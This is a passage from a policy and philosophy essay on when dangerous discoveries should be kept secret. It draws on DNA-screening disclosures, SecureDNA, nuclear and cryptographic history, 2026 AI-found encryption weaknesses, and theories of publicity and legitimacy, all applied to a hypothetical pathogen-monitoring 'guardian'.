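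Another RAND report, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), calls secrecy about the subject "infeasible and destabilizing". The materials are available worldwide, and many countries have the necessary scientists. If one country studied mirror life in secret, others might suspect it of making a weapon and start programmes of their own. Rivals could suspect the same of a guardian that studied mirror life in secret.

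Publishing a warning doesn't guarantee that the right people will hear it. In *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (July 2026), Parker, Crawford and colleagues found that few people outside specialist circles knew about the danger, and that governments had no plan for explaining it.

A guardian that foresaw a danger like mirror life would do best to publish the warning while nobody could yet make such an organism. If it waited until a small laboratory could do the work, the same warning would help attackers far more. The guardian could still withhold any shortcut it had found to making the organism, since scientists would not need that to understand why they should stop.

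### Telling only the people who can repair the weakness

When a defence is possible but not yet ready, the council can use managed access, giving sensitive information only to vetted recipients, with tiers of access matched to the danger. The best-documented example comes from the screening of DNA orders.

Companies that make DNA compare each order with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft asked whether AI tools for designing proteins could defeat this check. The tools could change a toxin's sequence while aiming to keep the protein's structure and function. Working only on computers, the two researchers produced thousands of altered sequences and tested them with two large DNA companies. The screening software missed many of them.

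Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how Jacob Beal, a scientist at a company that makes screening software, asked how dangerous the discovery was and whom the team could safely tell. The team reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment in a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include. For someone already in the room, Beal said, "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them". This rule applies Shevlane and Dafoe's question, whether people would have the knowledge anyway, to the choice of whom to tell.

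The team then followed a practice from computer security, in which researchers tell software makers about a flaw before they tell the public. Their first technical report was dated October 2023. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a preliminary paper, followed in December 2024, after suppliers had installed fixes. The repaired tools caught an average of 97 per cent of the reworded sequences that seemed most likely to work. The full study appeared in *Science* in October 2025.

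Quiet repair worked here because the weakness was in software, which a few suppliers could fix for many DNA companies without anyone needing to be vaccinated. The repair took little more than a year, about as long as an open repair takes in the illustrative model. When the two take equally long, secrecy is at least as good as openness in the model, whatever the rediscovery rate. But nobody knows whether an attacker found the same weakness in the meantime, so the project's success is weak evidence of how high that rate was.

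The repairs may not last. In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues tested four repaired tools on short fragments of reworded sequences in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two tools did well unchanged, and the other two improved after upgrades. The researchers concluded that the repaired tools were effective against widely used protein-design software, but warned that better design software could make the whole approach obsolete and that nobody yet had a working replacement.

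Wittmann and colleagues published their methods and conclusions but withheld the supplementary data as a potential information hazard. Researchers can ask for access through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, an organisation in Geneva. Other scientists can still check the work, although someone has to decide who counts as a legitimate scientist.

The pathogen guardian could handle a newly found gap in DNA screening in the same way, because it would have to tell only a few companies. It would be harder to keep a secret that thousands of hospitals needed in order to protect their patients.

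### Using a list that nobody can read

Managed access limits how many people know a secret, but every recipient can still leak it. SecureDNA, a free screening system that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022, lets DNA companies use a list of dangerous sequences without reading it.

Baum and colleagues describe the system step by step:

1. Scientists cut the controlled sequences into short pieces and remove any piece that also occurs in harmless organisms. For some of the pieces, which the system picks almost at random, they add altered versions that would probably still work.
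2. The scientists turn each piece into a scrambled code with the help of several key servers. The database stores only the codes.
3. When a customer orders DNA, the company's software cuts the order into pieces and scrambles them in the same way. A mathematical disguise prevents the key servers from seeing the order.
4. The database reports whether any codes match, and signs a dated record showing which version of the list it used.
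5. If there is a match, the company refuses the order unless the customer has permission from a biosafety officer.

Because the pieces are short, anyone with the key could scramble every likely sequence and see which codes are in the database. SecureDNA therefore splits the key among five servers, at least three of which must cooperate to use it, and limits how many pieces a company can check. No single participant has to know the whole list.

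Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. The system would have refused 0.27 per cent of the orders. Thirty of these refusals were false alarms, or about one in every 5,000 orders. All involved sequences missing from the public databases that the system uses to recognise harmless DNA.

SecureDNA publishes its software and hides its list and keys, as Kerckhoffs's principle recommends. But its operators can replace only part of the list. They can't change the sequence of a real virus, though they can regularly choose new altered versions of it, so an attacker who learned last month's choices would gain little.

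Publishing the software helped outsiders find a weakness. In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2026) studied the code and found that the servers could not reliably verify who was sending them queries. In some circumstances, an attacker could have evaded the limits that protect the list. The researchers reported the flaw to SecureDNA privately, and the system's next version included their fix.

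SecureDNA's developers told Sherman and colleagues that keeping the list secret was not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. Secrecy mattered more for the few new hazards that were not yet widely known. Sherman and colleagues still considered secrecy important, since attackers would also benefit from knowing which altered versions the system looks for. A guardian would have far more new discoveries to protect than SecureDNA does, so it would depend more on keeping its list secret.

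The system covers only the companies and machines that use it, and Baum and colleagues expect advances in protein design to gradually weaken it. Within those limits, the pathogen guardian could use a similar system to let every DNA company check orders against its most dangerous knowledge without giving any of them a copy. Each refusal would still reveal that something in the order was on the list, so the guardian would have to watch for customers who placed orders only to find out what the list contained.

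Baum and colleagues suggest that nations could one day use the system to screen for new threats without publicly acknowledging them. A guardian could do the same within hours of discovering a dangerous virus. If a laboratory's harmless order then matched the new entry, the laboratory might learn only that the company had refused it.

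## How long dangerous knowledge stays secret

Hiding a new virus on a screening list helps only until attackers learn about it another way. The argument for withholding dangerous knowledge depends on the assumption that a secret can last until a defence is ready. The council could test that assumption against secrets governments have tried to keep. Historians know most about those concerning nuclear weapons and codes.

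### The bomb

Some physicists tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret before any government asked them to. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938. The real Leo Szilard, like the one in Bostrom's story, then asked his colleagues not to publish measurements that could help show whether a chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published theirs anyway in the spring of 1939.

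By the summer of 1940 American physicists had agreed to hold back papers on fission. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that well-known nuclear scientists had stopped publishing on the subject, and he concluded from their silence that the Americans were working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one too.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had given Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb's design by June 1945, a month before the first test. The Soviet Union exploded a close copy in August 1949. That summer, American intelligence analysts still thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in 1953.

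The Soviet Union needed four years to build an atomic bomb even with the design, because it had to find uranium, build a reactor and make plutonium. Historians often estimate that spying saved it only a year or two. Nuclear history is a poor guide to how much time secrecy could give the pathogen guardian, because a group with instructions for a deadly virus would need skill and equipment but nothing as scarce as plutonium.

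The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made almost all information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, unless officials release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Ordinary classification starts when an official marks a document, but this rule also covers what a private citizen works out from library books.

The rule could not bind other countries. American scientists found the principle behind the modern hydrogen bomb in 1951. Andrei Sakharov and his Soviet colleagues reached it in 1954, largely on their own, as far as most historians can tell. Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs by 1968.

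Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no advanced training in physics, worked out roughly how a hydrogen bomb is arranged by reading unclassified material, touring weapons factories, and interviewing people who had worked on the bomb. *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article in 1979. The government sued, and in March Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. Such a country would be in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

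The lawsuit made the secret harder to keep. By asking for the ban, officials confirmed that Morland was broadly right, and other people began looking for the same information. One researcher found a report on hydrogen bomb design that officials had released by mistake in the public part of the Los Alamos library. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer in California, wrote his own account of the bomb in a letter to a senator, and a newspaper in Madison printed it on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, so no appeal court ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

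Nobody has shown that Morland's article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb. But a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, so the few countries that could have used the article already had most of what they needed. The case is weak evidence about whether it would be safe to publish the recipe for a virus.

### Two secrets of the codebreakers

Codebreaking is closer to the guardian's work in one way, because people can use a new attack on a cipher without rare materials. It also offers two clear cases of outsiders rediscovering a secret without a leak.

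In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency, showed that public-key cryptography was possible. In such a system, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and GCHQ kept both discoveries secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and a year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method as Cocks. None of the five knew about the British work, which GCHQ made public only in December 1997.

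The mathematics stayed secret for about six years, but the fact that GCHQ had found it first stayed secret for 27. Outsiders could rediscover the mathematics by thinking about the problem, but they could not deduce what had happened inside GCHQ. The same difference applies to the guardian's secrets. A biologist can find a deadly mutation by studying viruses, but can learn which laboratories the guardian mistakenly raided only from records or from someone who was there. Knowledge of threats is therefore among the hardest of the guardian's secrets to keep, and the record of its misconduct might be among the easiest.

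The second case is differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and uses the differences between the results to narrow down the key. IBM researchers knew of this attack by 1974, when they were designing the cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES). So did the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. After discussions with the agency, IBM strengthened DES against the attack and didn't explain why. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the technique in Israel and published it in 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, confirmed in 1994 that IBM had already known about it.

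For years, outside cryptographers had suspected the NSA of planting a weakness in the parts of DES that nobody would explain. The agency had helped to strengthen the cipher against differential cryptanalysis, but it couldn't prove that without revealing the attack. Biham and Shamir noticed that DES resisted the attack surprisingly well and that slightly altered versions were much weaker, which was a clue to what its designers knew. FEAL, a Japanese cipher designed without the NSA's help and published in 1987, turned out to be very weak against the same attack.

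### How far to trust the record

| Secret | Discovered | Who else obtained it, and when | How | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design of the plutonium bomb | 1945 | Soviet Union, 1945 | Spies | Under 1 |
| Principle of the hydrogen bomb | 1951 | Soviet Union, 1954 | Rediscovery | 3 |
| The same principle, kept from the public | 1951 | American newspaper readers, 1979 | Deduction from open sources | 28 |
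| The idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | Rediscovery | 6 |
| A practical public-key method | 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | Rediscovery | 4 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | Rediscovery | 16 |

The four rediscoveries took 29 years in total, a rate of about 0.14 a year. That is just below the 0.15 at which publication became the better choice in the illustrative model of a four-year repair. But with only four cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.30, even if the cases were independent and typical. In the model, secrecy is the better choice at the low end of that range and publication at the high end.

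These cases are also not typical, because historians can study only secrets that came out, and some people may have died without revealing their discoveries. If just one similar secret from the 1970s has been kept for fifty years, adding it to the sample cuts the estimate from 0.14 to 0.05.

The codebreaking dates are also biased in the other direction, because they mark the first published rediscovery and so can overstate how long a secret lasted. A foreign agency that found differential cryptanalysis in 1980 would have had good reason not to publish it. A guardian would worry most about this kind of secret rediscovery by an attacker.

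How long a secret lasts also depends on how many people are looking for it. Few people outside government studied codes in the early 1970s, but thousands of researchers now do, with help from AI. The events of 2026 are therefore a better guide to how long a mathematical secret can last now, although much of the evidence still comes from anonymous sources.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

In March 2026, Google announced that a quantum computer could break a form of elliptic-curve cryptography, a widely used family of public-key encryption systems. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs* that the attack needs 1,175 logical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer's calculations. Experts had thought it would take at least 20 times as many. The record in July was still just under 100 logical qubits, so nobody could yet carry out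 the attack.

Google feared that others would misuse the attack method or quickly improve it, so instead of publishing it, the company released a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan soon found that the proof system would also accept false claims, such as the claim that the attack could run without any of the logical operations it depended on. Google and its collaborators corrected the flaw in mid-April. Bischoff writes that the method itself stayed secret for only a few days.

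Until the correction, the proof gave outsiders no good reason to believe Google. Specialists still learned from the announcement that a large improvement existed and how large it was, which is an idea hazard even when nobody reveals the method.

The next findings came from AI systems. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) wrote that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers had been testing unreleased models in recent months, and the companies had promptly told the US government. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so no software update can remove them, and users have to switch to different algorithms. The companies didn't name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

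AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report, cites unnamed sources who say that Anthropic found a flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI largely reproduced the result in November. The site labels this a rumour from a credible outlet.

Anthropic handled another discovery much more openly. Its AI had found a new attack on some of the mathematics of lattices, which underlies the newest encryption standards, the "post-quantum" ones meant to withstand quantum computers. According to Shao's *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough* (2026), the company showed the results to several outside researchers on 16 November and published them on 30 November. Some of those researchers later joined the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers that assessed the work.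 One member, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, told Shao that running the attack would take "a computer much larger than the observable universe".

The company therefore published the attack that nobody could use and withheld the one that affects working systems. This is sensible, but people easily confused the two discoveries, and rumours of AI breaking encryption were already spreading. Sabin (2026) writes in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that earlier viral rumours had proved overblown.

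On 2 December the NSA urged the owners of the government's most sensitive systems to move to post-quantum encryption at once. It cited recent discoveries by AI companies as one reason but didn't say which algorithms the discoveries affected. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

Outsiders had already begun to work out the secret by that evening. The NSA's technical guidance listed the older algorithms that operators should look for in their systems. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, noticed that the list included the common 256-bit elliptic curves but left out larger curves and RSA, another public-key system. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also inferred that the attack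 ran on ordinary computers, because the agency had not mentioned any advance in quantum machines.

Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, later said that the company had received a briefing and that people should assume the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that one widely used 256-bit curve was broken, in the broad sense cryptographers use. These accounts disagree about RSA, and neither the companies nor the government has confirmed any of them.

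### The NSA's proposals

On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much tighter control. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries the story, which relies on two anonymous sources. They described three possible rules:

- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding in AI-backed codebreaking.
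- AI companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

The sources also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, notes that other outlets had already reported the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the one at Google. Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

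Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has publicly defended the government's right to decide how companies conduct such research and "who sees what when". There is a good argument for his view. Replacing the encryption in millions of devices takes years, and the NSA warns that some equipment may be hard to update at any point in its working life. Adversaries are also storing encrypted messages to read later. No upgrade can protect those messages once adversaries have the attack, but some of them lose value with each year the attack is delayed. An agency that heard from every company could also see how often they made the same discovery independently, which no single company can.

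Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of the anonymous sources said the pause had cost Anthropic nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese AI only 90 days behind American AI. If both figures are right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this kind of research.

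Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, argues that encryption becomes secure through open research and responsible disclosure. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device to which government agencies would hold spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually gave up the plan. If such research required clearance, someone like Blaze might need the government's permission to examine a government design.

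Limits on customers keep a powerful tool from people who couldn't find the attack by themselves, and Anthropic and OpenAI say they are already strengthening such limits. A first look doesn't have to stop anyone's research, though it could delay a warning to everyone else. Of the three rules, the clearance rule is the hardest to defend, because it would shut out many of the people who find and repair weaknesses. According to one source, some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work. The born-secret rule is similar, and it didn't stop Sakharov or Hansen.

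Soghoian's objection applies most strongly to a plan to keep an attack secret for years. It applies less to a short delay, since even a 90-day lead would help if defenders could finish the most urgent repairs in that time. But a pause in research doesn't slow foreign laboratories, and it prevents American ones from finding the next weakness first.

### What a warning gives away

On 2 December, the NSA turned a deep secret, one that most people did not know existed, into a shallow one. Valsorda needed only hours to narrow down what the secret was. An attacker who read his post would know where to look and that an ordinary computer was probably enough.

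The agency could have revealed less by telling operators to treat every older public-key system as equally suspect. Valsorda could not then have singled out the 256-bit curves. But some operators can't yet use the new standards and need to know which older algorithms are still acceptable, and the advice that helped them most was also the most revealing. The pathogen guardian would face the same conflict if it told hospitals to stock one particular antiviral drug, because the choice of drug would show attackers which family of viruses it was worried about.

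Vagueness can also do harm, because people who don't know what is wrong can't decide what to repair first. Soghoian complains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian encryption standards, named no algorithms in its statement of 3 December. He fears that organisations will panic and replace their encryption too quickly, causing important systems to fail.

Keeping quiet can itself give a secret away. In his letter to Stalin, Flyorov inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb because their physicists had stopped publishing on fission. To avoid a similar change in behaviour, a guardian could issue its advice on a fixed timetable. If it revised its drug stockpiles and screening rules every month, whether or not it had discovered anything, an ordinary revision would reveal little. This would not work for an emergency that required sudden and expensive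 changes.

### Rediscovery with AI

AI could shorten the life of a secret by letting many more people search for it. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that its Claude Mythos model had found on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. The attack roughly halved HAWK's security in bits and worked in a few hours against a deliberately weakened version. The cryptographer Matthew Green found no fundamentally new mathematics in it (*Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, 2026). The AI had combined well-known tools that human experts had failed to put together. Another capable AI could presumably do the same, so a secret of this kind is unlikely to last long.

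The autumn's findings support the same conclusion. Two companies separately found weaknesses in deployed cryptography within months of each other. If the New York Times' sources are right, OpenAI needed about a month to reproduce most of what Anthropic had found, compared with 16 years for differential cryptanalysis. But "reproduced" may mean that OpenAI's researchers knew there was something to find, and few attackers have AI as strong as OpenAI's unreleased models.

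If Anthropic made its discovery in October and the best Chinese models are the supposed 90 days behind, one of them might be able to make the same discovery in January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, with critical systems ready earlier, and most organisations will take longer. On these assumptions, the weakness would not stay secret until the repair was finished. However, a foreign laboratory would still have to look for it, and even an AI capable of finding it might fail to do so.

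The chance of rediscovery may stay near zero while rival AI is too weak, then rise sharply when a new model becomes strong enough, so a constant rate describes it badly. The guardian could test for this by giving the same problem to weaker AI systems in an isolated laboratory. If none of a hundred attempts succeeded, the secret would probably survive until rivals had better AI than the systems tested. If ten succeeded, the council should assume that attackers could find the answer soon. The council would learn more from such tests than from the history of the hydrogen bomb, provided that rivals' AI resembled the systems tested.

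### Who gets protected first

Whoever keeps an attack secret also decides who can prepare for it. In December 2026 the AI companies and the US government knew the details, and Cloudflare had received a briefing. Soghoian understands that everyone who knows has had to promise secrecy. Most other organisations, including those in other countries, had to rely on official hints and guesses like Valsorda's. DES had divided people in a similar way, because its users had protection they didn't know they needed while FEAL's users had none.

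Some of this inequality is unavoidable, because warning everyone at once would warn attackers too. But the body in charge may gain from leaving others exposed. An agency that reads foreign messages has a reason to delay telling foreigners that their encryption is weak. Castro recalls that the NSA secretly influenced an American standard for generating cryptographic keys, and that the standards institute withdrew it after the 2013 leaks.

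Wang (2026), a blogger, suggests in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that the NSA knew about the present weakness for at least 11 years. Wang notes that the NSA dropped a common 256-bit curve from its approved list in 2015, and that the algorithms it kept still seem to be sound. This is speculation, and the NSA would have made the same choice if it had only wanted a wider margin of safety. The public can't find out which explanation is right while the NSA keeps its discoveries secret. Soghoian argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should take part in any decision to withhold such a weakness.

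A guardian that existed only to protect people would have no use for an attack, but the states on the council that directs it might. If the guardian discovered a new virus and a vaccine against it, those states could secretly vaccinate their own citizens first, and other countries could not object because they would not know. The council could prevent this, without revealing anything about a virus, by publishing a rule in advance. The rule could require the guardian to tell every health ministry on the same day or explain any delay to inspectors from outside the council.

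## What the public must know for a guardian to be legitimate

Legitimacy is the right to exercise power. Many philosophers think that power over people is legitimate only if people can know its rules and those in power can defend them openly, a requirement called publicity. The council can publish a rule about warning every health ministry on the same day while keeping the virus secret. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to conclude that someone should be in charge because they know more. A guardian that understood viruses better than anyone else would still need a right to stop people's deliveries.

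Suppose the council gives the pathogen guardian the following "hold rule":

> The guardian may hold a DNA order for up to 72 hours without explanation if it estimates at least a 1 per cent chance that the order would help someone make a dangerous virus. It must then release the order or take the case to the inspectors.

### Kant's test

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for such rules in *Perpetual Peace* (1795): an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the rule behind it, its maxim, is incompatible with being made public. Because the test applies to the maxim, the action itself may be secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a police raid on the local mafia. The raid fails if the police announce its date, but they can safely announce that they sometimes raid without warning. The council can likewise publish the hold rule without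 saying which orders the guardian is holding today.

A maxim that passes the test may still be unjust. Kant's example is a ruler with irresistible power, who can announce that he will execute rebels because the announcement would not weaken him. By this reasoning, the stronger a despot is, the more of his maxims pass. A guardian that nobody could resist could announce that it would hold the orders of anyone who criticised it, and then do so. Kant may have meant something stricter, that an ideally rational public would have to accept the maxim, but in his examples he checks only whether announcing the maxim would defeat its purpose.

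The result also depends on how the council words the rule.

| Wording | What happens if the council publishes it |
|---|---|
| "Do whatever prevents a catastrophe" | Nothing goes wrong, because the wording rules nothing out |
| The hold rule | Attackers learn that the guardian may delay them, but not how to avoid it |
| "Hold any order from a buyer who bought these four machines in the past month" | Attackers buy the machines earlier |
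| "Hold order 4471 on Tuesday" | The buyer cancels the order and disappears |

Kant doesn't say how general a maxim should be, and the philosopher David Luban pointed out in 1996 that almost any policy can pass Kant's test if its wording is vague enough. A council could abuse this by publishing only the first line of the table. The hold rule is more useful to the public because the guardian could break it, for example by keeping an order for a week.

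Luban also suggested that a failed test is a sign of injustice when the people who would defeat the policy if it were published have good moral grounds for doing so. Attackers who would exploit a list of suspicious purchases have no right to succeed, so the council does no wrong by hiding the list. If the council announced that it was tracing infections to individual households, people might block the sampling because they didn't want their homes monitored. That is a respectable reason, so a council that hid the programme to avoid such resistance would probably be acting unjustly.

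Kant's publicity test is hypothetical, so officials can apply it in private and approve their own policies. Goertzel's AI nanny would avoid anything that most people would reject if told about it, but it could also apply that test in private and approve its own actions. Luban thought the best way to get policies that could withstand publicity was to make it more likely that they would be made public. Zinkin (2016) goes further and finds in Kant a moral duty not to keep one's maxims secret at all.

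### Rawls and rules that everyone knows everyone knows

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls made publicity a condition on principles of justice. People choosing the principles should assume that everyone will know them and will know that everyone else does. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, distinguishes this condition from two weaker ones. The weakest rules out a moral theory only if it could ever require everyone not to believe it. A stronger one rules out a theory that could require even some people not to believe it. Rawls's condition is stronger still, because people must also be able to acknowledge the principles to one another.

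Suppose the council sent every laboratory a confidential copy of the hold rule and forbade them to discuss it. Every laboratory would know the rule, but this would not meet Rawls's condition. A laboratory whose order had been stuck for a week would know that the guardian had broken its rule, but not whether anyone else would recognise the complaint.

Rawls also wanted rules to be definite enough for people to know what they require, and people to be able to see whether others comply. He was writing about the basic principles of a whole society, so applying this to one rule of one agency is a stretch. Still, only one of the two numbers in the hold rule meets the second requirement. Anyone can check the 72 hours with a clock, but nobody outside the project can check whether the guardian really estimated a 1 per cent chance.

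The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that justice often can't be so precise. Britons in the Second World War expected everyone to "do his bit", although nobody could say exactly how much that was. One reply is that people need clearer rules when a rule places a heavy burden on them compared with the good it does. On this view, the council could leave the grounds for a three-day delay fairly vague, but would have to define the grounds for closing a laboratory much more precisely.

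### Thompson's dilemma

Some policies fail if the public knows about them, but citizens can't consent to a policy they don't know about or hold anyone responsible for it. In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) saw this as a conflict within democracy, since citizens may want the policies that publicity would ruin. His solution was second-order publicity, which means deciding openly which officials may keep what kinds of things secret, and for how long. In Mokrosinska's (2018) summary, from *Why states have no right to privacy*, officials admit that they are keeping secrets, give their reasons in general terms, and tell people how they decide what to hide.

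Applied to the hold rule, Thompson's solution might add four provisions to the guardian's charter:

- The guardian may hide which orders it is holding and what made it suspicious.
- The reason is that attackers could otherwise avoid suspicion.
- This permission ends after five years unless the council renews it in a public vote.
- Customers learn within a year why the guardian held their orders, unless the inspectors agree to a longer delay.

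The last provision follows *Liberty, Secrecy, and the Right of Assessment*, which suggests that secret interference with people's rights can be legitimate if those people can assess the circumstances afterwards. The inspectors' role in it follows Stirnimann's proposal in *The Publicity Principle and State Secrecy* that someone independent of the authority hiding the information should review the decision to hide it.

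A customer might not wait a year to ask why an order was late. If the guardian admitted to holding the order, an attacker would know to run. American agencies facing a similar problem sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a rule permitting such answers can be public if people can debate the grounds for using it and there are procedural checks. The charter could therefore state that the guardian will neither confirm nor deny a hold during the first 72 hours, whoever asks.

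Thompson conceded that people who judge a policy only in general terms often miss what is controversial about a particular use. Voters might approve of holding suspicious orders and never learn that the guardian was holding orders from one country ten times as often as those from its neighbours. The council could reduce this problem by publishing the number of holds in each country, if the numbers were large enough to hide individual cases.

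### Whether authority requires even that much

Mokrosinska thinks people can authorise secret policies without Thompson's second-order publicity. Her argument has four steps:

1. A democratic government's decisions bind people because of who made them and how, whatever the decisions say, as long as they stay within certain limits.
2. Citizens can therefore authorise decisions without examining their content.
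3. If the content doesn't matter for authorisation, neither does knowing the content.
4. Citizens can therefore authorise policies whose content the government hides.

One reason to accept the first step is that people who disagree about justice still need a single set of rules, and it can matter more that someone settles the question than how they settle it.

Under this argument, citizens must still know how officials reached a decision. Mokrosinska also excludes deep secrets, partly because a government can't direct people to leave a secret alone if they don't know it exists. She and Thompson would therefore both want the council to publish a charter. They might disagree about a charter that said only that the council could classify whatever a majority of its members chose. People would know the procedure, which might be enough for Mokrosinska if they had validly approved it, but they wouldn't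 know the reasons Thompson requires.

The first step is also less secure for a guardian than for an elected government. Many of the people under the guardian would live in states that were not on the council, or under governments they had never voted for. If the procedure gave them no say, they would have more reason to judge the rules by their content. The point about settling disagreements is also weaker here. It is a good reason for every DNA company to use the same order form, even a mediocre one, but not for accepting a mediocre method of deciding whom to suspect.

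Defenders of deeper secrecy usually appeal to survival. Gabriel Schoenfeld, for example, defends the Manhattan Project's secrecy by arguing that self-preservation is the most basic business of a democracy. Mokrosinska replies in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), an essay on the Blog of the APA, that necessity can't give a government authority to break its own rules. Nobody can list all the emergencies in advance, and each unforeseen one is a reason to relax the rules again. She allows that people may later have no reason to regret what officials did, even if the officials had no right to do it. Following the philosopher David Owen, she calls this vindication rather than justification.

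An emergency exception would be even harder to limit for a guardian than for a state. States face threats to their survival only occasionally, but a guardian's whole job is to deal with them, so the exception could cover everything it did.

### Closed meetings and open results

The philosopher Brian Kogelmann defends a different kind of secrecy in *Secret Government* (2021). According to Jimmy Alfonso Licon's review for the Independent Institute, Kogelmann argues that voters dislike politicians who change their positions, so politicians can admit mistakes and offer compromises more easily in private than in public. His example is the convention that drafted the American constitution in 1787. The public learned only what the delegates finally agreed on.

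The evidence on open debate is mixed. The political theorist Jon Elster argued that an audience improves debate, because speakers who want to seem fair must argue from the public interest and may come to believe what they say. But Daniel Naurin found that industry lobbyists in the European Union appealed to self-interest more in public than in private. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that expert advisers at central banks were less willing to contradict a respected colleague when the public could read the discussion. A scientist on the guardian's council might similarly hesitate to say in public that a famous virologist had set the 1 per cent threshold too high.

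Kogelmann's argument could justify closing the meeting at which the council drafts the hold rule, but not hiding the rule itself, since his example ended with a published constitution. Elster would combine closed committees with open debates in the full assembly, so that any deal has to withstand public criticism. Kogelmann's argument also has little relevance to the guardian's reasoning, because the guardian has no voters to please and can change its mind without embarrassment.

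### The case for hiding the rules

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick made the best-known case for hiding moral rules themselves. He was a utilitarian, who judged actions by how much they add to everyone's happiness. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argued that an action can be right if nobody finds out about it and wrong if people do. For example, a lie may do good while most people refuse to lie, but if everyone came to think such lies were acceptable, they would become less reluctant to lie. Sidgwick concluded that enlightened people may follow principles they would not teach to everyone, and that they should keep this conclusion fairly secret too. Philosophers call this view esoteric morality.

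Suppose the guardian finds that it occasionally needs ten days to investigate an order. If laboratories knew that it sometimes broke the 72-hour limit, many would make their own DNA, which would be harder to monitor. The guardian could publish the limit anyway, break it twice a year and blame the courier for the delays. On Sidgwick's view this might be right, and the guardian should also conceal that it ever makes such exceptions.

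Bernard Williams condemned this outlook as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He objected that a small elite manages everyone else by rules it doesn't follow itself. In *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick. They accept that people may disapprove of some of the view's implications, but don't think this shows the view is false. Eggleston, who also rejects the publicity condition, argues that it begs the question against utilitarians and demands too much of a moral theory. If utilitarians are right to judge everything by its consequences, they should judge the teaching of a moral theory the same way.

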